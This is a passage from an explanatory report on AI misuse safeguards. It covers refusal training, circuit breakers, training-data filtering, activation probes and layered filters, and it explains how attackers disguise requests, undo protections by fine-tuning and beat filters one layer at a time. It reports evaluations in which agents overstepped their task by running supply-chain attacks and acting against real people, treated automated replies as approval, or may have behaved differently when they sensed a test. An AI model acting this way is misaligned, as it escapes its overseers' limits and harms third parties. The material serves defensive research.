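where p is the probability that the model gives to that word after the request and the words before it. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts the loss from about 2.3 to 0.1. The training data also needs harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals about chemistry would probably refuse to help with chemistry homework. Developers often add a later stage in which the model writes several replies to one request, people or another model score them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more common.

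A model trained this way may learn what harmful requests usually look like rather than what makes them harmful. If every example of question 7 in the training data mentions a warehouse wall, a riddle with the same answer may not trigger the refusal. In 2024, OpenAI published a method called deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. The developer gives the model a request and the policy, and the model writes out its reasoning and a reply. Another model, which also has the policy, scores the results. The developer keeps the high-scoring results, deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. A further round of training rewards replies that follow the policy. A school chatbot trained like this could solve the riddle in its reasoning, recognise the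 result as the answer to question 7 and withhold it.

Timm and colleagues report that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer. They suggest that the extra reasoning gives the model more chance to recognise a trick, or gives a separate monitor more text in which to find one. Only the first would still help if the monitor crashed.

Models usually refuse harmful requests that are made without disguise. For their leaderboard, Timm and colleagues compiled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains, and had outside experts review half of them. The experts disagreed most about the chemistry and explosives requests, so the researchers checked how the models handled these undisguised. Every model almost always classed the request as harmful and did not comply. This was true even of the Grok and Gemini models that later complied with hundreds of disguised attacks,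 so a model may classify a plainly worded request correctly and still answer it when it is disguised. The models were also hosted services, and their filters may account for some of the refusals.

Few studies measure trained refusals and filters separately on the same attacks. In Anthropic's 2025 study, trained refusals alone made little difference against a sample of testers' prompts. The testers had written those prompts to get past a guarded system, so refusals probably do better against ordinary misuse. Still, this is a poor result for what would be the only protection during a filter outage.

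### Circuit breakers

Refusal training works on what the model writes. Circuit breaking, a method from 2024, works on the activations from which the model would write a harmful answer. The developer keeps a copy of the original model for comparison, adds small trainable components to several of its layers, and runs harmful and harmless examples through both versions. Training then reduces a loss with two parts:

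L = a · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + b · ‖g − g′‖

Here h and h′ are the activations that a harmful example produces in the original model and in the new one, g and g′ are the corresponding activations for a harmless example, and a and b are the weights on each part. The cosine is 1 if two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose a model had only two activations, and a harmful example produced (3, 4) in the original model. If the new model also produces (3, 4), the cosine is 1 and the penalty is largest. If training turns the activations to (−4, 3), the cosine is 0 and the penalty disappears. A harmless example that produced (1, 2) in the original should still do so, and a drift to (1, 3) adds b to the loss. Training therefore preserves how the model processes harmless text and disrupts how it processes harmful text.

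Circuit breakers depend on what the model is processing rather than on how the user phrased the request, so they may work in situations that trained refusal does not cover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of biology papers. The researchers used the questions as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge and designed them to be trivial for anyone who had the summary. Models with circuit breakers resisted answering correctly even when the prompt contained the summary.

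However, the circuit breakers rapidly stopped working when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text with no particular connection to biology. A company could disable them by accident in the same way when adapting a model to its own documents.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning sensitive material by removing it from the training data. Modern models train on hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so O'Brien and colleagues automated the selection. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A simple program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. These made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. The stricter version of the filter removed them all. In the milder version,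 for part of the data, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), on filtered and unfiltered data. The standard four-choice test was a poor way to check whether the filtered models lacked the knowledge, because always picking the longest answer would score 46%. The researchers therefore dropped every question that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also used a version in which the model rated each answer without comparing it with the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The filtered models lost no measurable ability in other subjects.

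The researchers also tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on relevant text. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 305 million tokens, over ten times as much as earlier protections had withstood. Most earlier protections had failed within a few hundred steps.

However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a training run of ten thousand steps costs only about $50 in computing. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable documents and knows how to train a model, which may be the harder part.

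Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of sentences. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Among other things, they measured how well each model's predictions about mutations correlated with laboratory results. In the largest model, filtering lowered this correlation by 0.124 for viral proteins and barely changed it for others. The effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it.

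Training on the missing proteins then restored almost all the ability that the filter had removed. For the largest model and the most expensive measure, this cost between $47 and $79. Training that model originally took about 5,700 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations), by the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter for each token. Undoing the filter took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, less than 0.5% as much. The retrained models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this probably wouldn't matter to someone who wanted the viral ones.

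These results conflict less than they seem to, because data filtering is the hardest known internal protection to undo, yet undoing it still takes few resources. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly describes such filtering as slowing or deterring adversaries without blocking them. Fine-tuning a biological model has historically taken time and skill, but coding agents may now supply some of the skill.

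A filtered model can also use information it never learned, without further training, if a user or a search tool supplies it. In the test with summaries of biology papers, the filtered models answered well when the prompt contained the summary. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the information with a search tool probably gains little from the model. They also suggest that a provider could offer everyone a filtered model and give only trusted users a database of sensitive material for it to consult.

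Some abilities are too general to remove by filtering the training data. Zhuo and colleagues argue that many cyberattacks depend on reasoning about how a system works rather than on memorised examples, so removing malicious code from the data would leave most of the ability in place. Similarly, the school could remove every mention of question 7 from the training data and the chatbot would still be able to subtract 96 from 408.

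O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false biology, hoping this would protect better than ignorance alone. It failed, and it often raised the models' scores on the real questions. The researchers suspect that even wrong documents made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

### Reading the model's internal state

An activation probe is external, as the copying test shows, but it uses information from inside the model. The simplest kind calculates

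s = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The list h contains the model's activations at one point in its computation. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight from the list w, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.2, −0.4, 0.8) and b = −2, the total is 2.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 = 1.2, and the score is about 0.77. A real model has thousands of activations at each layer, but the calculation is the same.

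To find w and b, developers run labelled examples through the model, save the activations, and adjust the probe until harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. The probe learns whatever separates the two groups, which may be length rather than harm. Developers therefore need harmless examples that resemble the harmful examples in every way except harm, and some disguised harmful ones.

A probe may detect a disguised request that a text filter misses, because once the model has decoded the message, its activations may contain the plain request. This depends on the model representing a decoded request much as it represents an undisguised one.

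Khatri and colleagues tested how much a probe can learn from activations. They ran prompts through Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and saved the 4,096 activations of the final layer at the last token. Their probe was a network of six layers with 12.6 million parameters, much larger than the one-line formula above. They measured it by F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful items that the probe flags):

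F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, the probe reached 99.1%. On two other sets, it nearly matched guard models with over 500 times as many parameters, and beat some of them.

| Safeguard | Parameters | F1 on BeaverTails | F1 on AEGIS 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of Khatri and colleagues | 12.6 million | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| BeaverDam | 7 billion | 89.9% | Not reported |
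| WildGuard | 7 billion | 84.4% | 81.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | Not reported | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 billion | 71.8% | 76.8% |

The probe took less than a millisecond, while the model typically needed 50 to 500 milliseconds to write its reply. This speed is an advantage, and the probes in Constitutional Classifiers++ also take little compute. The accuracy comparison is weaker because the researchers copied the guards' scores from earlier papers and trained the probe on other examples from the same collections. Most of the guards probably had not been trained on those collections.

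The 99.1% result is also less relevant to covert attacks than it seems, because Khatri and colleagues used only the plain prompts in WildJailbreak and left out the disguised ones. They list resistance to attackers as future work, so their claim that an attacker cannot easily counter the probe is untested. They tried only one model and one layer. They also conclude that safety information in the activations is linearly separable, meaning that a formula like the one above could sort it. But a six-layer network can sort things that no such formula can, so its success doesn't establish linear separability.

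The probe had a precision of 85.8% and a recall of 81.4% on AEGIS 2.0. If half the prompts in that test were harmful, the probe flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. An operator with a million requests a day could not use it alone at that setting, though it might serve as the first stage of a cascade.

A probe also can't stop anything by itself, because outside code has to act on its score. Khatri and colleagues run the probe on the same machine as the model, so a crash of that machine can't leave the model running without the probe. But if only the code that reads the score fails, and the system fails open, the model will still answer, and the evidence in its activations will go unused.

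Some trained protections also depend on something outside the model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. The stricter behaviour is in the weights, but something outside them has to flag the user. If a high-risk user isn't flagged, Astra presumably applies its ordinary boundary.

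### What survives, and what travels with the weights

| Protection | Filter crash | Disguised input | Fine-tuning | Someone else has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Lost | Often fails | Remains, but the model may learn to disguise its replies | Lost |
| Activation probe | Lost if the crash stops the code that acts on the score | May work, but Khatri and colleagues did not test it | May need retraining, because the activations change | Lost |
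| Trained refusal | Remains | Sometimes fails | Easily removed | Remains until they retrain the model |
| Circuit breakers | Remain | May work where refusal fails | Lost quickly, even with harmless text | Remain until they retrain the model |
| Filtered training data | Remains | Works, unless the user supplies the missing knowledge | Lasts longest, but costs under $100 to undo in the cases studied | Remains until they retrain the model |

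The last column follows from the copying test. Someone who runs the weights on another computer uses their own code and has no reason to run a filter. A developer can publish a guard model along with a model's weights, but users can leave it out.

This matters because developers rely most on the kind of protection that doesn't travel with the model's weights. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, 95% of frontier language models have safeguards, which rely heavily on filtering while the model is in use. Only 1.4% of the other biological AI models it examined had any safeguards. Those that did rarely used such filters and more often filtered the training data or added protections after training, perhaps because many of their developers expected to release the weights.

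Stealing the weights would have the same effect as releasing them. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, and Anthropic's restriction to trusted customers isn't stored in them, so a thief who copied the public model would also have the restricted one.

Even if nobody steals a closed model, its filters restrict access to an ability only until open models acquire it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The open models may have been trained to refuse some requests, but if somebody finds a way around those refusals, the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

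### Tests with the filters switched off

Evaluators often turn filters off because a filter that blocks an attack also hides what the model would have done. AISI did this before the release of GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation of ordinary security work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI switched off the classifiers that should block cyberattacks and recorded how often models carried out supply-chain attacks on software outside the scope of their task. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with shared software that other people will install.

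Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, did so in 6.3% and 0%. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a full attack. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

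The result is good evidence that Astra's training did not reliably keep it within bounds once the classifiers were off. It doesn't show how often Astra would overstep in normal use, where OpenAI's classifiers are meant to intervene. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised signs of a simulation. This could bias the result either way, since a model might be more careful in a test or more reckless where nobody can be hurt. Nobody had asked Astra for an attack, so the simulation tested whether it stays within its task and provides little evidence about whether it would refuse a criminal who asked for help.

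GPT-5.5's score of zero could reflect restraint or a lack of skill, because a model must be both willing and able to complete an attack. AISI's later test of hacking ability makes a lack of skill more plausible for older models. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and told models to take control of part of it, again with safeguards disabled, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

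The models' success in that test indicates how much capability the filters have to keep from being misused, although the network had no human defenders and a setup mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Their success is not evidence of poor restraint, because they were following instructions.

OpenAI's own test ranked two of the models in the opposite order. The company designed it after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. The test gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the permitted targets. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. The company also says Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions while browsing or doing office work.

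Both results could be right. OpenAI built its test around a failure it already knew about, and it may have trained Astra to avoid similar ones. Astra did much worse in AISI's simulation, which used a different situation. AISI also drew on earlier incidents, and it warns that evaluators still lack a good way to find failures that no previous model has shown. A score of 0% on a company's own test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. The independent result deserves more weight for an operator who wants to know what happens when the classifiers fail.

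AISI also had an unplanned demonstration in an earlier evaluation, when it gave several models the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times with access to the real internet. AISI found that an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled.

The software developer Simon Willison found this entirely unsurprising, given that AISI had disabled the classifiers and connected the agents to the internet. His criticism of the setup is fair, but if a model should be expected to attack strangers once its classifiers are off, nobody should count on its training to stop it during an outage. The agents did not attack strangers in the other 112 runs, so their training, or the lack of any reason to attack, was usually enough to prevent it. But they did so in one run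 in twelve, which is too often to be reassuring.

### Why not rely on internal protections?

An internal protection is hard to inspect. Anyone at Anthropic can read the rules behind its classifiers, which are in plain English, but a trained refusal to help with nerve agents has no readable text and no single location in the weights. Developers have to infer it from the model's behaviour on the requests they think to try. For the same reason, they have difficulty confirming that a model lacks harmful knowledge. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes research in which harmful knowledge appeared to persist in the hidden layers of biological models after developers had filtered the training data, and common techniques could recover it.

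Internal protections are also slow to change. Anthropic could narrow Fable 5's biology filter without changing the model, but a developer who finds dangerous material in the training data has to retrain the model from scratch to remove it properly. In the study by O'Brien and colleagues, training took roughly 120 times as much computing as the classifier that sorted the data. Trained refusals and circuit breakers are quicker to revise, but each revision changes the model for every customer, and the developer has to check that nothing else got worse.

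Refusal training is also easy to undo with further training. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier finding that fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, leaving them intact. If that is right, refusal training hides dangerous knowledge without destroying it, and a little more training can bring it back. Filtering the training data avoids this because the model never acquires the knowledge, which probably explains why this protection lasts longer.

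The last of these objections matters least to a school whose filter has crashed, because pupils can't retrain a chatbot by typing to it and can't access the weights on the provider's servers. It matters most for open or stolen models, where only the internal protections remain and attackers can take as long as they like.

But the school can weaken the model's refusals itself, for example by paying the provider to fine-tune the chatbot on its textbooks so that the explanations match what teachers say in class. The textbooks could remove the refusals even though they are harmless, just as harmless Wikipedia text undid the circuit breakers. The school might not notice while the filter is running, because the filter would still block question 7. Somebody would have to turn the filter off and ask the question to find out whether the model still refuses.

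## When do several layers protect better than one?

If the chatbot still refuses question 7 with the filter off, the school has two protections that can each work without the other. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all cite defence in depth in their safety plans. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that people who recommend layers don't say what a layer is worth. A layer's value depends largely on how often it misses the same requests as the other layers.

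### The argument for layers

The argument for defence in depth has three premises: each layer stops some harmful requests, the layers miss different requests, and a request does harm only if it gets past all of them. Nuclear engineers reasoned this way long before AI developers did. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of a power plant, which needs reliable equipment but also surveillance and an emergency plan in case the equipment fails.

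The psychologist James Reason's 1990 account of accidents in complex systems became known as the Swiss cheese model. Each protection is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. Some holes are latent, meaning that an earlier mistake does no damage until another protection fails. A school has a latent hole if fine-tuning has removed its chatbot's refusals and a working filter hides the loss.

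Whether every layer must fail before harm occurs depends on how the operator connects them. Suppose the school has two filters, which miss 5% and 10% of harmful requests and make their mistakes independently. If either filter can block a request, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the time. If the school instead uses a cascade, the second filter checks only what the first has flagged and makes the final decision. A harmful request then gets through if either filter misses it, which happens 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5% of the time.

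A cascade saves computation and clears false alarms, but its later stages can't catch an attack that the first stage misses. Claude Fable 5's router has the same limitation because a request reaches the weaker model only if the classifier flags it. Fable 5's trained refusals do add a layer, since they apply to everything the classifier lets through.

When any layer can block a request, the layers' false positives add up. Two filters that each flag 0.5% of harmless requests would together block up to 1% of them, or 10,000 a day in a service that receives a million harmless requests daily. The operator therefore needs to know that a new layer will catch harmful requests the old one misses.

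### What a shared cause does to the numbers

Multiplying 5% by 10% is correct only if a miss by one filter makes a miss by the other no more or less likely. Suppose instead that some shared cause, such as a disguise that neither filter can decode, defeats both on 4% of harmful requests, and that they fail independently on the rest. If c is the share of requests on which the shared cause defeats both, and p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, the joint miss rate is

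c + (p₁ − c)(p₂ − c) / (1 − c)

Out of 10,000 harmful requests, both filters miss 400 because of the shared cause. The first filter misses another 100, for a total of 500, and the second misses another 600, for a total of 1,000. Among the remaining 9,600 requests, these additional misses overlap by chance on 100 × 600 / 9,600, or about 6. Both filters therefore miss about 406 requests, or 4.1%, compared with 50, or 0.5%, if they failed independently.

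The formula also shows which improvements are worth paying for. In each row below, the first filter still misses 5%.

| Second filter | Its own miss rate | Misses from the shared cause | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 10% | 4% | 4.1% |
| More accurate, but just as prone to the shared cause | 5% | 4% | 4.0% |
| No more accurate, but less prone to the shared cause | 10% | 1% | 1.4% |
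| Crude, with mistakes unrelated to the first filter's | 50% | None | 2.5% |

In an example from Dung and Mai, ten layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but would be no better than one layer if they always failed together. A filter that misses half of all harmful requests can therefore add more protection than one that misses 5%, if it catches requests that the other layers miss. For similar reasons, Dung and Mai would often prioritize research funding for a less reliable method over a more reliable one if the less reliable method has weaknesses that existing methods don't share.

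An operator often can't identify a shared cause but can count how often two layers fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a formula that needs only the correlation between the layers' failures, ρ:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two filters have miss rates of 5% and 10%, a correlation of only 0.1 between their misses raises the joint miss rate from 0.5% to about 1.2%. The shared cause in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54. At that level, the second filter still cuts misses from 5% to 4.1%, so a correlated layer can help, but the benefit may not justify adding it.

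### Separately written programs that failed together

Two layers may still fail together even if different people built them. Software engineers once assumed that separately built versions would fail independently in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption.

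Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. The researchers then ran every program on a million random tests. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed. Students having attended the same university didn't explain the overlap, since every shared fault that the researchers analysed involved programs from both universities.

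One shared fault came from simple geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student, working independently, checked only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. Similarly, a request that is hard for one filter to judge may be hard for another for the same reason.

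Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the researchers accused them of misstating what it involved. The original paper was fairly cautious. It covered one small program and concluded that separate versions may be less reliable together than the theory predicts, but it left open whether the method was worth using.

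A recent repeat supports both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents and tested the 48 programs that passed an initial check. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. They traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Still, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. The size of this benefit doesn't apply to layered safeguards, because a vote among three programs fails when two are wrong, while layered safeguards fail only when every layer misses the attack.

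A modest claim of independence is easy to test. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the two filters in the example would both miss about 5 if they were independent and about 41 with the shared cause. But to be 95% confident that two layers jointly miss fewer than one harmful request in a million, a developer would need about three million tests without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such extreme levels of reliability.

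### Do AI safeguards fail together?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures among checks on AI agents' actions. The test set had 1,119 proposed actions, including 560 that should be blocked. One check was a list of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text. The others were judges, language models that read each action and decide whether to allow it.

The rules missed 13.4% of the actions that deserved blocking, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independent misses would have overlapped on 1.1% of these actions, but both judges missed 5.2%. In the formula above, a shared cause that defeats both judges on about 4.8% of harmful actions would produce this result. Choosing judges from different companies brought no clear advantage.

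Judges may miss the same actions because those actions are hard to judge, not necessarily because the judges share a flaw in their construction. Yang estimates that difficulty explains 32% to 62% of the shared misses beyond what independence would predict, depending on how difficulty is measured. The good result for rules and judges is also provisional, because the data were consistent with independence but too few to establish it.

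Improving one layer can leave the whole system no safer. In the study, new rules for cloud services cut the rule list's misses by a fifth. But when Yang added them to a system that already had the original rules and three judges, they stopped no further harmful actions, because the judges had already caught everything the new rules could. Each layer also has to catch enough on its own. On a set of actions outside the subjects it was written for, the original rule list missed 52.9%, so it let through about half of whatever the layer paired with it missed.

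Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The safeguards included a guard model, two activation probes and several simpler filters. The researchers ran an automated attack against each safeguard separately and recorded which of 100 harmful requests succeeded. For pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, attack success had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like good evidence that those safeguards share weaknesses.

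The researchers then attacked the model several times with no safeguard, making different random choices each time. Success in one run correlated with success in another at 0.62. Since there were no safeguards to share a weakness, most of this correlation must have come from some requests being easier to get answered than others. Adjusting for this difference in difficulty removed 71% of the association between safeguards. The remaining correlation was too uncertain to attribute to any particular pair. A developer who measures only the raw correlation could easily replace a layer that wasn't causing the problem.

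Most of the seven layers contributed very little, so the school would have bought seven safeguards and received roughly the protection of one. The guard model cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, and five of the others made no measurable difference. A different kind of attack succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time. The full set also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, rather than the 60% that separate measurements had suggested, so the school would have lost most of its innocent users.

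### Why attackers change the arithmetic

A miss rate is an average over a chosen set of requests. It is a reasonable guide to accidents, because the timing of a server crash doesn't usually depend on whether a request is dangerous, but it is less useful for attacks, because attackers choose what to send. If each of 1,000 varied attempts has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^1,000, or about 99%. The attacker can then reuse the successful method, and the miss rate for their requests may be close to 100%.

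The benefit of layers against an attacker is better measured in tries than in percentages. Imagine a gate with two padlocks, each with 1,000 possible combinations. If a thief can tell only whether the gate opens, he has to find both combinations at once, which may take up to 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 tries. If each lock clicks when its own combination is right, he can solve them one at a time, which takes up to 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 tries.

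Anthropic's testers made about 114 queries an hour. At that pace, a million tries would take a year without a break, while 2,000 would take less than 18 hours. The longer search also gives the operator many more failed attempts to notice. A chatbot that names the layer that refused lets the attacker work on one layer at a time. If the school's error message reads "blocked by the output filter", a pupil knows that the question got past the input filter and that only the reply still needs a disguise.

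The figure of a million tries is an upper limit. If one disguise defeats both layers, 1,000 tries are enough, regardless of the error message. The layers can also strengthen each other, since a trick that gets past one filter may spoil the request for the model or trigger another filter. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore argue that tests of separate layers can't predict how well the whole system will resist an attack, since it may do better or worse than those tests suggest.

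To study this, McKenzie and colleagues put an input filter and an output filter around Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Both filters were versions of Gemma 2, a smaller general-purpose model from Google, given instructions and a few worked examples but no special training. The researchers had the output filter read only the reply, so that text written to fool the input filter wouldn't reach the output filter directly.

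Anthropic's exchange classifier reads both sides of a conversation, which gives it the context to recognise a disguised reply but also exposes it to any text the attacker has written to confuse filters. Neither this design nor a classifier that reads only one side is clearly better. A developer could run both, but this would take more computing and produce more false positives.

Three existing attack methods that took no account of the filters all had a 0% success rate on ClearHarm, a set of requests with no innocent use. The test favoured the defence because the filters could refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most services would accept. An attack that targeted the layers one at a time succeeded on 71% of the same requests, and a version prepared on a substitute system succeeded on 33%.

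Ordinary attacks succeeded 0% of the time against the filters, while an attack designed around the same filters succeeded 71% of the time. This is strong evidence that testing with ordinary attacks can't establish how much protection layers give. McKenzie and colleagues still regard the 0% as support for defence in depth, and for most users it is, because few people who misuse a chatbot will design an attack around its filters. Those few are still a worry, especially if they share the attack.

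They mainly recommend making all refusals look alike. When a filter blocks a request, for example, the system could have the guarded model write the refusal, so that the user can't tell whether the filter or the model blocked the request. They also suggest sending each request through every layer even after one has flagged it, so that the response time doesn't reveal which layer did.

Both measures have drawbacks. The school would pay for answers that nobody sees, and a pupil whose innocent question set off the filter would get no explanation. Claude's apps notify users when a classifier sends their request to a weaker model. This is fair to legitimate users, but an attacker also learns that the classifier intervened. Anthropic may consider that acceptable because the filter is hard to beat even for someone who knows it is there. Such a message would do more harm to a system that relies on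 several mediocre filters.

Uniform refusals wouldn't stop attackers who prepare an attack on a substitute system, because they need no clues from the real one. To make such attacks harder, McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to publish their filters or closely related ones, and to train the filters on private data or build them from an unreleased model. Such secrecy is fragile, but its purpose here is to make the filter's mistakes differ from those of any model the attacker can practise on.

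### What filters and internal protections have in common

A filter and a trained refusal sound like very different layers. How different they are depends on why one of them has failed.

| Cause of failure | Filter | Trained refusal | Do both fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter's server crashes and the system fails open | Checks nothing | Works as before | No |
| The school fine-tunes the chatbot on textbooks | Works as before | May weaken | No |
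| The filter can't decode a disguise | Lets the request through | May work once the model has decoded it | Sometimes |
| The request has a convincing innocent excuse | May believe it | May believe it | Often |
| The developer's policy omits a danger | Has no rule to apply | Has no rule to apply | Yes, if both follow that policy |
| The user splits the harm into innocent questions | Finds nothing to block | Finds nothing to refuse | Yes |

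The case for combining a filter with trained refusal is clearest when the filter crashes. A second filter on the same server would crash too, but trained refusal would keep working. If the refusal training misses 10% of harmful requests, a pupil who waits for an outage would get 10% of them through instead of all of them.

That figure assumes that the refusal works against the people who would exploit an outage. Trained refusals made little difference against the prompts that Anthropic's testers wrote in 2025, so they would have done little to stop a skilled attacker with such prompts once the filters were down. Adding an internal protection removes a single point of failure only to the extent that it can stop attacks on its own.

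A second layer may help against some disguises more than others. The model may decode and refuse a message that the filter was too weak to read. But a request that gets past the filter by claiming to come from a teacher checking an answer key may well get past the model too. A guard model and a trained refusal both rely on a language model's judgement, so they should behave more like two of Yang's judges than like a judge and a list of rules, though nobody seems to have measured this pair directly.

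Similar training also makes the layers more likely to fail together. Developers often create training examples with language models, and they may use the same examples, or the same written policy, to train both the filter and the model's refusals. A shared policy has the same role as the specification in the programming experiments. If it is unclear about some requests, both layers may learn the same wrong response to them.

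Layers can also share weaknesses when they depend on the same base model. A guard model trained from a copy of the model it guards starts with the same blind spots. An activation probe is tied even more closely to the guarded model, because its only input is that model's activations. One probe that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested on Vicuna caught 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none that an attacker had adapted to it, because the attack changed the activations until they looked harmless. The same kind of probe on Llama 2 caught 49% of the adapted requests, so the Vicuna result may not hold for other models.

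Removing dangerous material from the training data probably complements an external filter better than refusal does, because it doesn't depend on recognising the request. A disguised request that gets past both the filter and the refusal still won't produce the answer if the model never learned it. Removing the data fails mainly when users supply the missing knowledge or retrain the model, and neither has much to do with why external filters fail.

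No combination of these protections catches a pupil who splits question 7 into innocent-looking sums. In the formula, the shared cause then defeats every layer 100% of the time. Adding another layer helps only if it uses different information, such as a record of everything the pupil has asked.

### Shared failures among training methods

The same problem arises when developers combine several internal protections. Dung and Mai compared seven methods for making AI systems safe and asked which conditions could make each one fail. They focused mainly on powerful systems that might cause catastrophes themselves, rather than on users misusing chatbots.

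Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies already train models. In human feedback, people score a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer. In AI feedback, another model scores the answers according to written rules. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

The other four are further from standard practice or work on a different part of the system. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering, which includes circuit breakers, changes the activations linked to ideas such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined results. The last is Bengio's Scientist AI, which has no goals.

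| Condition | Methods that may fail |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to pay the method's cost | Scientist AI, iterated amplification, possibly debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate, Scientist AI |
| The model learns early on to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering, iterated amplification |
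| AI systems cooperate against their overseers | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate, iterated amplification, possibly Scientist AI |
| Further training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
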